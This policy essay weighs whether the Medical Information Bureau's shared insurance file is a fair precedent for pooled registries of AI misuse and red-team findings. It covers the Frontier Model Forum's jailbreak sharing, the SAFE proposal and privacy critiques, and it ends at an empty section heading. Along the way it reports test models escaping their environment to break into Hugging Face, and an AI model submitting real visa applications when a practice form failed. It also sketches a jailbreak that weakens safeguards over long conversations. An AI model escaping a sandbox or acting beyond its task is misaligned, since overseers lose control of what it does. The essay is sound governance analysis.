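# The Medical Information Bureau as a precedent for a shared registry of AI misuse and red-team findings

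## How the Medical Information Bureau works

The Medical Information Bureau, now called MIB Group, is a database that North American life insurers have shared since 1902 to catch applicants who conceal a health condition. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to exchange similar warnings about people who misuse the models and about weaknesses that hired testers find in them. A fuller shared registry is an obvious next step. The Bureau's history may predict the problems such a registry would have: new uses of the data, harm to people listed in error, and a single database that attracts attackers.

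Life insurers have to price policies on facts that applicants know better than they do. A mortality table covers the average person of a given age, but to price a policy for a particular applicant, the insurer needs a medical history. Someone whom one company has already turned down has a reason to leave out part of that history when applying to the next. *Computerized Medical Records and the Right to Privacy* (Boyer, 1975) gives this as the reason life insurers have long shared their findings with one another.

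The Bureau is a pooled registry, a store of records that competing firms contribute to and may all search. It holds person records, which are entries about identifiable people or accounts. An AI company's note on a banned user would also be a person record.

### Origins and ownership

In 1897 insurers set up a predecessor, the Rejection Bureau or Rejection Exchange, which filed its cases under a system close to Dewey Decimal, according to BusinessMirror's *The Medical Information Bureau*. In 1902 the medical directors of 15 life insurers founded the Medical Information Bureau (MIB). Their companies had lost substantial sums to omissions and fraud that they had not caught when people applied, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Inside the Medical Information Bureau* (1999), the transcript of a 1998 session at which the Bureau's staff described their work. MIB says in a short company history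 from around its centenary that the founders also thought it unfair to charge honest applicants more because a few others lied.

The Medical Information Bureau's own accounts all give 1902 as its founding date, which is the safer date to use. *Computers, Health Records, and Citizen Rights* (Westin, 1976), a study for the US government's standards agency, gives 1909.

A subcommittee of the medical directors' professional association ran the Bureau until 1945. It became a separate association in 1946 and a Delaware membership corporation in 1978, BusinessMirror reports. Insurers still own it and it still operates on a not-for-profit basis, according to MIB's consumer guide (2021). The firms that supply and search its records are therefore also responsible for its rules.

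### The life of one record

Before a life insurer may search the Bureau's file or add a finding to it, such as an applicant's high blood pressure, the insurer must give the applicant a notice explaining the Bureau's part in the process. The applicant must also sign an authorization that names the Bureau as a source of information alongside the applicant's doctors. MIB's *The Exchange of Information with the Insurance Applicant's Consent*, the Bureau's public account of its workings, describes this procedure.

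If an applicant refuses to sign the authorization, the insurer will usually refuse to process her application, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Protecting Privacy in Computerized Medical Information* (1993), a study for the US Congress. Boyer found that most authorization forms did not mention the Bureau until the press and Congress began to criticize it. The Bureau adopted rules on notice and authorization only in 1974, some seventy years after its founding. Westin attributes the change to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law on companies that compile reports about consumers, while Boyer cites pressure from the insurance commissioners of Pennsylvania and Massachusetts.

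The insurer then underwrites the application, which means judging the risk and setting a price. Its examiner measures the woman's blood pressure. John Detwiler, the Bureau's marketing manager, explained in the Society of Actuaries session that members must report anything they find that bears on illness or lifespan, whether or not the applicant buys the policy. The report is a short string of codes. Insurers don't typically file one for healthy people who get standard terms. They may also report a normal result that updates an older, worse one, such as a later reading showing that the woman's blood pressure has come down.

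The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Bureau does not check whether reports are accurate. Their accuracy therefore depends on the reporting insurer's information and where it came from. In the early 1970s, that information could be weak. The Bureau's executive director estimated in 1973 that 14 percent of its data came, through insurers, from investigative agencies such as Retail Credit, whose inspectors questioned neighbors and employers. According to Boyer, from May 1974 members could report personal and financial details only if the applicant had supplied them. MIB says its codes are now based only on information that a member collects with the applicant's authorization.

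A year later the woman applies to a second insurer and leaves out her blood pressure. The second insurer gives her the same notice, obtains the same signature and searches the file. In 1998 the Bureau's software needed only a name, a date of birth and a place of birth to find a probable match. Detwiler told the Society of Actuaries audience that about 22 percent of searches brought back a reply, although the Bureau held records on only 3 or 4 percent of Americans and Canadians. Part of that gap exists because the people on file are people who apply for insurance, and some of them apply often. Part of it is probably mistaken identity, since Detwiler said that the insurer has to work out for itself whether the reply concerns its own applicant.

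If the match is good, the code alerts the second insurer to the condition the woman left out. Had she disclosed it, the code would have agreed with her application. The insurer now asks her to explain the discrepancy, according to MIB. It may not decline her or raise her premium because of the code alone. It has to investigate, for instance by ordering an examination or writing to her doctor, and base its decision on what it learns. There is some evidence that insurers do this. Detwiler attributed as much as 8 to 10 percent of underwriting requirements (the tests and records that insurers order) to Bureau reports.

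If the second insurer finds nothing, it can ask the Bureau to request details from the company that filed the report. That company is free not to answer, and in 1998 slow answers were probably the insurers' most frequent complaint about the Bureau. The procedure was weaker in the 1970s. Replies concealed which company had reported, the Bureau limited how many requests an insurer could make, and a competitor had little reason to help, according to Boyer. The Bureau also put little effort into policing the rule against relying on a code alone. It had one man spot-checking compliance in 1973 and two investigators by the middle of 1974, for more than 700 insurers. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by 1993 twelve states had made it illegal to base a decision solely on a Bureau record. Checking still takes time and money, so an underwriter in a hurry is tempted to rely on the code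 alone.

Insurers can contest most policies for two years, and in 1998 an insurer could pay eight cents to have the Bureau check an applicant's name against new reports every night during that period. If the second insurer discovers something that the woman hid from both, the first one learns of it and may try to rescind her policy.

The Bureau removes the blood-pressure code from her file seven years after the first insurer reported it. In the 1970s, Bureau officials described this to Westin as a chance to start afresh "with a clean slate". MIB now explains it by the Fair Credit Reporting Act's ban on reporting obsolete information. The Office of Technology Assessment described a stricter rule in 1993, under which the Bureau purged a record only if it had received no further report on the same person in the meantime. She can also get a copy of her file and dispute it before the code is removed.

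After seven years, MIB deletes only the codes, including the one for her blood pressure. Under its *Consumer Privacy Policy*, last updated in June 2026, it keeps her name, her other identifiers and information about the policies she applied for. It uses them to help families find a dead relative's lost life insurance, searching applications made since 1996, and to compile an anonymous monthly index of insurance applications. Both are secondary uses, meaning that members or outsiders use a record for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it. Neither looks harmful, but she would be wrong to assume that MIB keeps nothing about her after seven years.

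### What the file leaves out and what it holds

The Bureau does not store medical files. According to MIB, it has no examination reports, doctors' statements, laboratory results, prescription histories or X-rays, and no information from creditors about whether people pay their bills. It does not score people. The codes also omit the reporting insurer's decision, so a second insurer cannot tell from them whether the first accepted the applicant, charged extra or declined.

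Omitting the insurer's decision matters because an underwriter who could see that a competitor had refused someone might copy the refusal. With only a code for high blood pressure, the underwriter still has to judge how it should affect the price. The 1897 body seems, from its name, to have circulated rejections, whereas the Bureau circulates the grounds on which an insurer might reject an applicant.

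Members supply nearly all the content. The exceptions are names from government and United Nations sanctions lists and a code that the Bureau generates when someone has applied for life insurance unusually often. Most codes concern health. Others cover dangerous hobbies, criminal activity, bad driving, foreign travel and possible financial trouble.

This list has both shrunk and grown. Westin recorded in 1976 that members no longer had to report reckless driving, hazardous sports or an applicant's finances. The Bureau had also kept codes for sexual behavior and "social maladjustments", and members no longer had to report those either. By 1998 members again had to report a bad driving record if they learned of one, and hazardous sports also had a code. When the people who run a registry expand what it collects or what it is for, this is called mission creep.

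The Bureau also collects more identifiers than it once did. In 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the identifiers were name, birth date, state of birth, occupation and a single letter that usually stood for a region of residence. Bureau reports did not include Social Security numbers then, and the Bureau thought it increasingly unlikely that they would. The 2026 privacy policy lists Social Security numbers, postal codes and policy numbers among the data the Bureau has collected in the past year. That list also covers a service for data on existing policies, so some of these items may not be stored with medical codes.

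### Reading an entry

Westin printed a typical report from the early 1970s, without the name: "11AG39 IND; DR; A 14AP72; 258ZMC-340". (The second digit of the last number is hard to read in the scanned copy.) Westin translated the report as a whole, so matching the translation to the parts of the code takes some inference. In two places, the later description of the identifiers suggests a different reading.

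| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 11AG39 | Born on August 11, 1939 |
| IND | Indiana. Westin takes this as the state where the man lives; the identifiers that the Office of Technology Assessment lists suggest that it is where he was born |
| DR | A physician by occupation |
| A | Left unexplained by Westin; probably the letter for a region of residence |
| 14AP72 | The Bureau received the report on April 14, 1972 |
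| 258ZMC | A psychoneurotic disorder, with two or more episodes in the past five years, reported by a medical source |
| 340 | A normal cardiogram |

The letters after 258 presumably give the source, timing and number of episodes, though Westin does not say which letter stands for which detail. The entry would also have included specific values if the cardiogram had been abnormal, and any physical symptoms the psychiatric trouble had caused.

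MIB now describes its codes as brief summaries that mostly stand for "broad, general categories" and lack the detail an underwriter would need for a decision. The physician's entry is more specific. In about forty characters, it records that a particular doctor had repeated psychiatric episodes, and how recently. Other codes of the period could show which part of the body was affected, whether a surgeon had operated and whether the information came from a hospital or a private doctor, according to a 1974 magazine article that Boyer quotes. The list shrank from more than 300 codes in the mid-1970s to about 220 in 1998, and the shorter list fits the Bureau's description somewhat better. The Bureau keeps the meaning of the codes confidential and likens them to a simple form of encryption.

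### Size, and the move from cards to computers

In 1971 the Bureau handled 19 million requests from its members and sent back more than 500,000 reports containing adverse information. Members filed 2.2 million new coded reports that year and paid $9 million for the service. About 700 insurers belonged to the Bureau, and its file covered 11 million people, by Westin's account. In 1993 it still had about 700 members, but checks had risen to 22 million a year and the file covered 15 million people in the United States alone.

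By 1998 the Bureau had about 600 members, which ran about 65,000 searches a day, down from a peak of 100,000 as the industry's applications declined. That is roughly 17 to 24 million searches a year, depending on whether the daily average includes weekends. Records on 3 or 4 percent of Americans and Canadians would have covered roughly 9 to 12 million people. So neither the number of searches nor the size of the file grew much over almost three decades. The file probably stayed about the same size in large part because the seven-year rule removed old codes as members added new ones.

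The membership has since fallen to roughly 360 life and health insurers in the United States, Canada and the Caribbean, according to MIB's 2026 policy. Member count is a poor measure of the Bureau's reach. In 1998, only about half of the roughly 1,200 insurance carriers on the books were members, but Detwiler estimated that members checked more than 90 percent of the policies that required medical underwriting. Many of the other carriers were inactive shells, and nonmembers often passed part of their risk to a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) that ran the search itself.

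For its first seven decades, the Bureau had no computer and kept its records on three-by-five-inch cards at several places around the country. When a request came in, clerks pulled the cards by hand and mailed the results to the insurer. Some of the larger companies made so many requests that they kept their own card files, which a central office updated from time to time, according to the Society of Actuaries transcript.

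The Bureau put the file on a computer in the early 1970s. Boyer reports that about 500 of its roughly 700 members soon had terminals in their offices and could search the file directly, at around 20 cents an inquiry, while the rest still wrote in. The computer was not linked to other data banks at first, and Entmacher (1975), in *Medical Information Bureau*, an article in the journal of the American Medical Association, listed this as one of the safeguards.

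Computerization cut the cost of a search but made it easier to steal every record at once. To copy the whole card file, a thief would have had to carry off cabinets. A computer that answers hundreds of insurers within moments has to store everyone's records in a form that a machine can copy just as quickly. Concentrated exposure is the loss that one break-in can cause because many contributors' records are in one place. Detwiler promoted the Bureau as the industry's "choke point". By 1998, insurers' computers sent about three-quarters of its daily searches automatically.

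## What AI companies already share about misuse

AI companies have had a private exchange of this kind since 2025, run by the Frontier Model Forum and far smaller than the Bureau. The Forum is an industry body with six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that deals with frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Its July 2023 mandate was to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks.

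The Frontier Model Forum began modestly, by briefing researchers at member firms on work that another member had published, such as OpenAI's reports on people who abuse its models, or several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its own safeguards) that Anthropic had found. By March 2025 all the members had signed a voluntary agreement to share such information with one another, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

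### The Forum's agreement

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. The Forum's examples are "potential threat actors", their methods of attack and the technical traces they leave.
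- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Much of the everyday fraud that AI companies deal with probably falls outside the agreement. The definitions do not cover someone who asks a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam and gets them without any trick, because that person has not broken into the model or manipulated it, and the model has not shown a dangerous capability. The Forum also says that it intends the sharing for major risks to national security and public safety.

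Members may use the information they receive only for purposes on a closed list, which the Forum published in May 2026 in the issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The nine purposes are detecting threats, developing safer models, planning for incidents, evaluating models, building safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding flaws in the member's own systems. Using a rival's jailbreaks in a sales pitch would presumably break the rules. Most of the listed purposes are also restricted to safety and security. For instance, a member may generate training data from shared information, but only to close known safety gaps.

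Most of these uses concern models rather than people, but the entry on detecting threats includes "threat actor profiling", which means working out who an attacker is and how they operate. The agreement also covers "potential threat actors", so members may exchange records about people. This is not certain, because a threat actor can also be a government agency or a hacking group that outsiders know only by a nickname. But investigators usually start a profile from accounts, email addresses and internet addresses, and the published terms do not exclude any of these.

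The Forum's list has no equivalent of the Bureau's rule against declining an applicant because of a code alone. A member may use shared information to improve systems that detect "potential misuse", but it is unclear from the list whether a member may close an account only because another company reported the user. The Forum's public descriptions also include nothing about telling people that a member has reported them.

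In February 2026 the Forum announced, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including "jailbreak repositories". It said the material on vulnerabilities might include "artifacts" as well as information, which suggests that members share working jailbreaks and not just descriptions of them. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

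### What the Forum has not made public

The Forum's exchange may not be a pooled registry yet. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a written statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the Forum's executive director called it a "private information-sharing channel", which could mean a shared database or something closer to a secure mailing list. A database would keep the records in one place. If members instead send one another whole collections of jailbreaks, each of six companies may hold a copy, and a thief would only need to breach the one with the weakest security.

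The Forum says it built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In its announcements, issue brief and testimony, it does not say where the shared material is stored, how long members keep it, or whether anyone logs who looks at it. It also has not said how much material its members have shared.

The exchange will probably grow beyond its six signatories. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try out voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and would set up further channels with governments where needed. Its 2023 mandate already mentioned governments. In May the Forum said it also wanted to "develop, host and distribute" safety tools and resources, some of which would be too sensitive to publish. Hosting them would move the Forum closer to running a central store.

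### Three kinds of record

A fuller registry could hold three kinds of record, each with different risks. The entries below all come from one invented case. Someone steals files from a medical supplier, then uses Company A's AI assistant to sort them and draft a ransom letter. The assistant refuses at first, but the user finds a way around the refusal. Three weeks later, Company A notices and closes the account.

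Company A could first file a person record, so that other companies can recognize the user:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contributor | Company A |
| Identifiers | Email address, phone number and payment card, in a scrambled form that other members can match but not read |
| Network details | The internet addresses behind the account, with dates |
| Reason | Extortion |
| Evidence | Automated alert, plus confirmation by a human reviewer |
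| Doubts | Someone may have taken over the account from its real owner |
| Action | Account closed on May 14, 2026 |
| Delete after | May 14, 2028 |

This entry is much like the Bureau's codes. Company B searches for a new customer's phone number and gets a match, much as the second insurer in the earlier example got a code for high blood pressure. But leaving out the "Action" field, as the Bureau leaves out the insurer's decision, would achieve little here. Companies would mostly file such records about people they had banned, so the record's existence would reveal the decision. Company B also has no equivalent of an insurer's medical examination to test whether its new customer is an extortionist, though it can watch what the customer does or ask Company A for its evidence.

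The next kind is a misuse report, a company's account of how someone used its model for harm:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | April 23 to May 14, 2026 |
| What the user did | Sorted stolen business files and drafted a ransom letter |
| What the model did | Refused twice, then helped with both tasks |
| How the company noticed | An automated alert on the wording of the letter |
| Known harm | One victim, which has gone to the police |
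| Who was responsible | Probably one person acting for money, with no sign of a government |
| Response | Closed the account and added an alert for similar requests |

Other companies can learn from this report what to look for without learning who the user was. The report becomes a person record once Company A attaches the account details, and even without those details someone might recognize the victim. The report is also embarrassing for Company A, because its model complied and its staff took three weeks to notice.

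Company A then asks testers to find out how the user got past the safeguards. People in the industry call such hired or invited attackers a red team, and what they write up is a red-team finding:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Company A's assistant, spring 2026 version |
| Found by | An outside tester under contract |
| Weakness | Safeguards against extortion weaken in long conversations |
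| Reliability | 31 successes in 50 attempts |
| Other models | Also works on one of three competitors' models |
| Status | Partial fix on June 3, 2026 |
| Attachment | Full text of the conversations that worked |

This record describes no person, and most of its danger is in the last field, the attachment. A tester at a competitor can use the attached text to check within minutes whether the competitor's own model has the same weakness. A thief can use it against Company A's model until the fix is complete, and against the competitor's model for as long as the competitor does nothing. The Bureau holds nothing like this. Someone who stole the psychiatric codes of the physician in Westin's example could humiliate or blackmail him, but could not use them to harm strangers.

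Some red-team findings stay relevant longer than others. Once a company fixes a jailbreak, the text of that jailbreak is much less useful. But if testers find that a model gives real help with a dangerous task in biology, that finding holds for as long as anyone can run the model, and the notes on how they got the help remain sensitive too.

The Forum's categories only partly follow this division. Vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern correspond roughly to red-team findings, while threats could include both person records and misuse reports. Given the "jailbreak repositories", members certainly exchange material like red-team findings, but it is unclear whether they exchange person records. The Bureau's experience is most relevant to person records, the only kind it has ever held.

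### Public reports and compulsory ones

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already publish some of this information in reports on people who abuse their models. Drawing on such reports, Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack, and that fairly unskilled criminals had used AI to develop and sell ransomware. One attacker had built malware that used a general-purpose model to write harmful functions as it ran.

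Anyone can read these misuse reports, including attackers, so a company has good reason to leave out the wording of a jailbreak that still works or the details that let it recognize an account. Another company's security team would most like to have that information, and a private exchange is useful mainly for sharing it.

Companies must also report some incidents to governments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to the state. In the European Union, developers report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office under the AI Act and a code of practice on how to comply with it. The Act requires officials who handle this information to protect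 trade secrets.

In slides for a government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Sharing through the Forum is voluntary and continuous, and runs in several directions, whereas a mandatory report goes one way, to an official, after a specific event.

The legal channels would be a poor substitute for a registry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for a compulsory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the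 lessons with the rest of the industry.

GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. It argues that broad duties produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The second argument is plausible, but the Forum has an interest in the outcome because its members would have to file the reports. The evidence so far favors GovAI, which points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, not through the reporting laws. Nobody outside the Forum can check whether near misses reach its voluntary channel.

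Candor carries legal risk in either system. A good incident report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and frankly. Meserole made a narrower request, asking Congress for clear guidance on when the government might have to disclose what a company had told it voluntarily.

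The US government is also building its own channel for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026 a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing the process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the agencies. Hoefer notes that these practices cover an AI agent that oversteps its limits without instruction. They treat an attack by an outsider, such as a jailbreak, as a separate matter.

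For example, one of Anthropic's models was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. A record of this would help other developers and would not blame any user, because no user had asked for the real applications.

### Proposals for a wider exchange

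Several groups proposed something larger in the second half of 2026. None of their plans would clearly pool all three kinds of record.

The most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the draft, which the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organizations, released for comment on August 4. Organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. SAFE would analyze the reports, notify anyone affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice, possibly with reusable tests and detection rules. It is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of safety problems from people in aviation. As outlined, SAFE would be less like the Bureau than its name suggests, because it would mostly give members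 conclusions, whereas the Bureau lets them look up individual records.

Supporters of the proposed SAFE initiative argue that the usual way of reporting software flaws does not suit AI agents. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, "there's no patch to issue". He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

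SAFE might still accumulate sensitive information. According to TinyFish's critical commentary, *flight recorders without immunity*, the draft calls for the full record of an incident, including prompts, the agent's use of tools, and credentials. Such a record could easily contain a working attack and personal data about the people the agent dealt with. TinyFish also criticizes SAFE for lacking the protections of the aviation system, which removes names before storing reports and grants the people who file them immunity from enforcement action.

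The other weak point is that without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, SAFE would miss much of what the leading developers know about misuse of their own models. None of the three had joined the alliance within about a week of its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). By then it had more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the Forum, contributed software.

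OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes press reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

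Setting standards for incident reports does not require storing them, but deciding what every company must record, and in what format, is much of the work of building a registry. The companies have not settled who may join. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and that some people in the industry fear the body will keep competitors out.

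In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for reporting serious AI incidents across borders, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted other countries and companies to be able to learn from each failure.

Other proposals would bring in the intelligence services. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center", where the US government and the frontier developers would combine what they know about people trying to misuse AI. Three Washington policy institutes have made related suggestions. The companies see what their users type, the government has classified intelligence on who those users may be, and neither sees the other's information. Hersman is most worried about biological weapons, for which government and industry have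 no established way of sharing information. Of the current plans, the fusion center is the most likely to involve records on individual people, and it would make those records accessible to the government.

Hersman's main example is a dispute over a jailbreak. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak behind the decision was narrow, and it restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the confusion on a lack of shared facts and settled procedure, which a permanent center might have supplied. The episode may also make such a center harder to build, because a company that lost two products for 18 days over one jailbreak has a reason to keep the next one out of any database that officials can search.

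## Three views of what the Bureau's history shows

Someone deciding whether to build a wider AI exchange could draw any of three lessons from the Bureau. Privacy advocates have long treated files like the Bureau's as a warning against pooling sensitive records at all. The Bureau and its supporters present it as proof that a narrow exchange can be useful and safe. Many people who work on AI security take software flaws as their precedent and don't discuss insurance. Nobody seems to have compared the Bureau with an AI registry directly, so each view below combines what its holders have said about one kind of registry or another.

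### The case against pooling

The case against pooling assumes that people find new uses for any large collection of records, that a shared file spreads mistakes and hides them, and that a single store gives a thief more to take. On this view, these problems can arise even when the people who build and run a registry act in good faith, so a worthy founding purpose offers little reassurance.

The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that once someone has compiled information for one legitimate goal, other well-meaning people want it for goals of their own. Its example was the use of taxpayer records to track down parents who were behind on child support. The agency credited a stronger version of the warning to Janlori Goldman of the American Civil Liberties Union: the desire to use the data for some other "laudable goal" becomes irresistible. The desire is strong because collecting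 the records is the expensive part, and each further use costs little. Whoever proposes a new use can also point to a particular benefit, such as a child who gets financial support, while everyone in the file loses a little privacy.

Wolfe and Dame (1995), in *Comments on S. 1360*, worried about who would approve the new uses. They wrote for Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organization, against a US Senate bill that would have let researchers see medical records that identified patients, without asking them, if a review board agreed. The board would belong to the researchers' own institution and would probably share their opinion of how much research matters. Wolfe and Dame attacked medical data banks in general and did not mention the Bureau, but their point applies to it because the insurers that use the file also own the organization that sets the rules. AI companies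 would be in the same position if they ran their own registry.

Civil-liberties groups have made a similar case against a database that social media companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-led body. The database holds hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company recognize new uploads of a known terrorist image or video. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes how such arrangements grow. Companies identify a threat they could fight better together. Critics object that a central list endangers free speech, but they lose the argument because the threat is serious and the companies promise to keep the scope narrow. Later, someone cites the arrangement's success as a reason to build another for a threat that is harder to define. Douek traces this pattern from images of child abuse to terrorist propaganda, and then to proposals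 covering disinformation and hate speech. A registry of AI misuse might expand in the same way, starting with biological weapons, where hardly anyone would object, and eventually including political content.

Vague entry rules make this easier. When the companies announced the terrorism database in 2016, each planned to keep using its own definition of terrorist content. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, predicted in *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent* (2016) that this would lead to mission creep and that governments would press for additions. It called the database a "new point of centralized control", where a government that wanted something removed could put pressure on one shared list instead of approaching each company separately.

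A mistake in one company's records normally hurts someone once, but in a pool it can follow them to every member. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says a wrong classification in the terrorism database "echoes" across platforms. This can happen even if every member is free to decide how to treat a match, as GIFCT's members are. CDT expected small companies to block whatever was on the list, because they could not spare the staff to check it and would struggle to justify keeping something a larger company had condemned. In *From Database to Blacklist*, Garfinkel (1990) found the same deference among landlords. A lawyer told him that once landlords heard of an eviction case against an applicant, they "don't want to hear anything else".

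Errors in a private pool are also hard to find. Douek pointed out in 2020 that nobody outside GIFCT's membership knew what the database contained or which company had added an entry, and that no independent body could audit it. Garfinkel reported similar complaints about the Bureau's confidential list of codes. The public can hardly object to a code without knowing it exists, and one past code had stood for "sloppy appearance", according to Robert Ellis Smith, the editor of *Privacy Journal*.

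Most of the dispute over GIFCT has concerned images and videos. But the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarizes a discussion about human rights and content moderation, reports that companies are now moving toward sharing "signals" such as usernames and web addresses. It warns that this raises the risk of misidentifying people and of using signals for purposes beyond the original one. Sharing signals also makes the platforms' database more like the Bureau's, because a wrong match on a username may lead a platform to remove someone's account rather than a single post.

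The argument about theft comes mainly from the Office of Technology Assessment. An intruder can copy computer records without removing anything, so the victims may never find out. The intruder may also be able to add, change or delete entries unnoticed. In a registry of banned AI users, an attacker could erase their own record or add a false one about somebody else. Some critics thought that security measures didn't address the main problem, since keeping intruders out achieves little if too many people have authorized access.

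The people who make these arguments are less absolute than the view their arguments support. The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that computers might protect records better than paper does, for instance by releasing only what a payer needs. CDT thought a clear and very strict standard for entries would help resist pressure for additions. Douek favors cooperation on some material, provided outsiders can check it and the people affected can appeal. If such safeguards can hold, new uses are not inevitable, and how the founders set up the registry matters a good deal.

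### The case for a narrow exchange

Defenders of pooling argue that without it, someone whom one AI company bans for extortion can open an account with a competitor, just as a declined applicant can try another insurer. Douek also takes this problem seriously, because when large platforms remove extremists, smaller ones with fewer staff tend to see more of them. The US congressman Ro Khanna has suggested that platforms pool warnings about disinformation, much as banks share data on fraud, so that someone thrown off one platform could not simply join another. Sharing can also protect speech. Douek gives the example of a one-man website that joined GIFCT and so avoided having to remove everything in Arabic. One participant in the Global Network Initiative discussion thought that not using shared databases probably carried greater human rights risks than using them, particularly for children.

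The Bureau defends itself by arguing that the danger of a shared file depends on what it contains, who can search it and what they may do with a match. MIB (2016) made this case in a point-by-point reply to AnnualMedicalReport.com, a website that had criticized it for years. It pointed to its limits on access, the applicant's authorization and the ban on deciding from a code alone. It called that ban one of its most important principles. It also argued that even someone who decoded the entries could not use them for identity theft or financial fraud.

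MIB's answer to the charge that it runs a blacklist is that an insurer learns nothing new from the code when an applicant discloses the condition, so an honest applicant should have no reason to worry. This is probably its best moral argument, because a blacklist punishes people for their past, whereas the Bureau's file should affect them only if they leave something out now. But the argument assumes that the code is right. An applicant who truthfully reported good health would look like a liar if the file contained someone else's illness. The argument also applies poorly to AI companies, which generally don't ask new customers whether a competitor has banned them, so a banned user has no chance to disclose it.

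MIB handles mistakes through disclosure and correction. People can request their file, which names the insurer that reported each item and the insurers that recently received it. If someone disputes an item, the insurer that supplied it must investigate. MIB also audits its members, and it cites the small share of disclosed files that need correcting as evidence that its records are accurate. In Entmacher's 1975 account, the medical directors of member companies were mainly responsible for ensuring that their firms followed the rules. A member could obtain information only when it had a genuine application or claim to assess.

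The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow scope on practical grounds. It calls its agreement "deliberately narrow" and argues that well-defined categories bring together the technical teams that can act on the information. Under a vague mandate, companies would send one another a lot of material that nobody could use, while people who needed a warning might not get it. Companies would also share less if they feared that sharing would help a competitor or expose them to penalties and lawsuits. If the Forum is right, members have a selfish reason to limit a registry's purposes, because one that took on too many would lose its contributors. But this self-interest would not protect the people in the file from a new use that suited every member.

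GIFCT defends its database much as MIB defends its own. Entries must meet set criteria about who produced the material and what it shows, and each member decides what to do with a match. Douek accepts that members have this choice but doubts that most small platforms have the time or money to use it. The Bureau's rule against relying on a code alone has the same problem.

The Bureau is older than the full set of safeguards that MIB describes, which is only about fifty years old because the rules on notice and authorization date from 1974. Those safeguards may also depend on American law, which treats the Bureau as a consumer reporting agency, a body that regularly assembles information on consumers for reports used in decisions about them. An AI registry could copy the Bureau's rules and still have nobody outside the industry to enforce them.

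### The case for a different precedent

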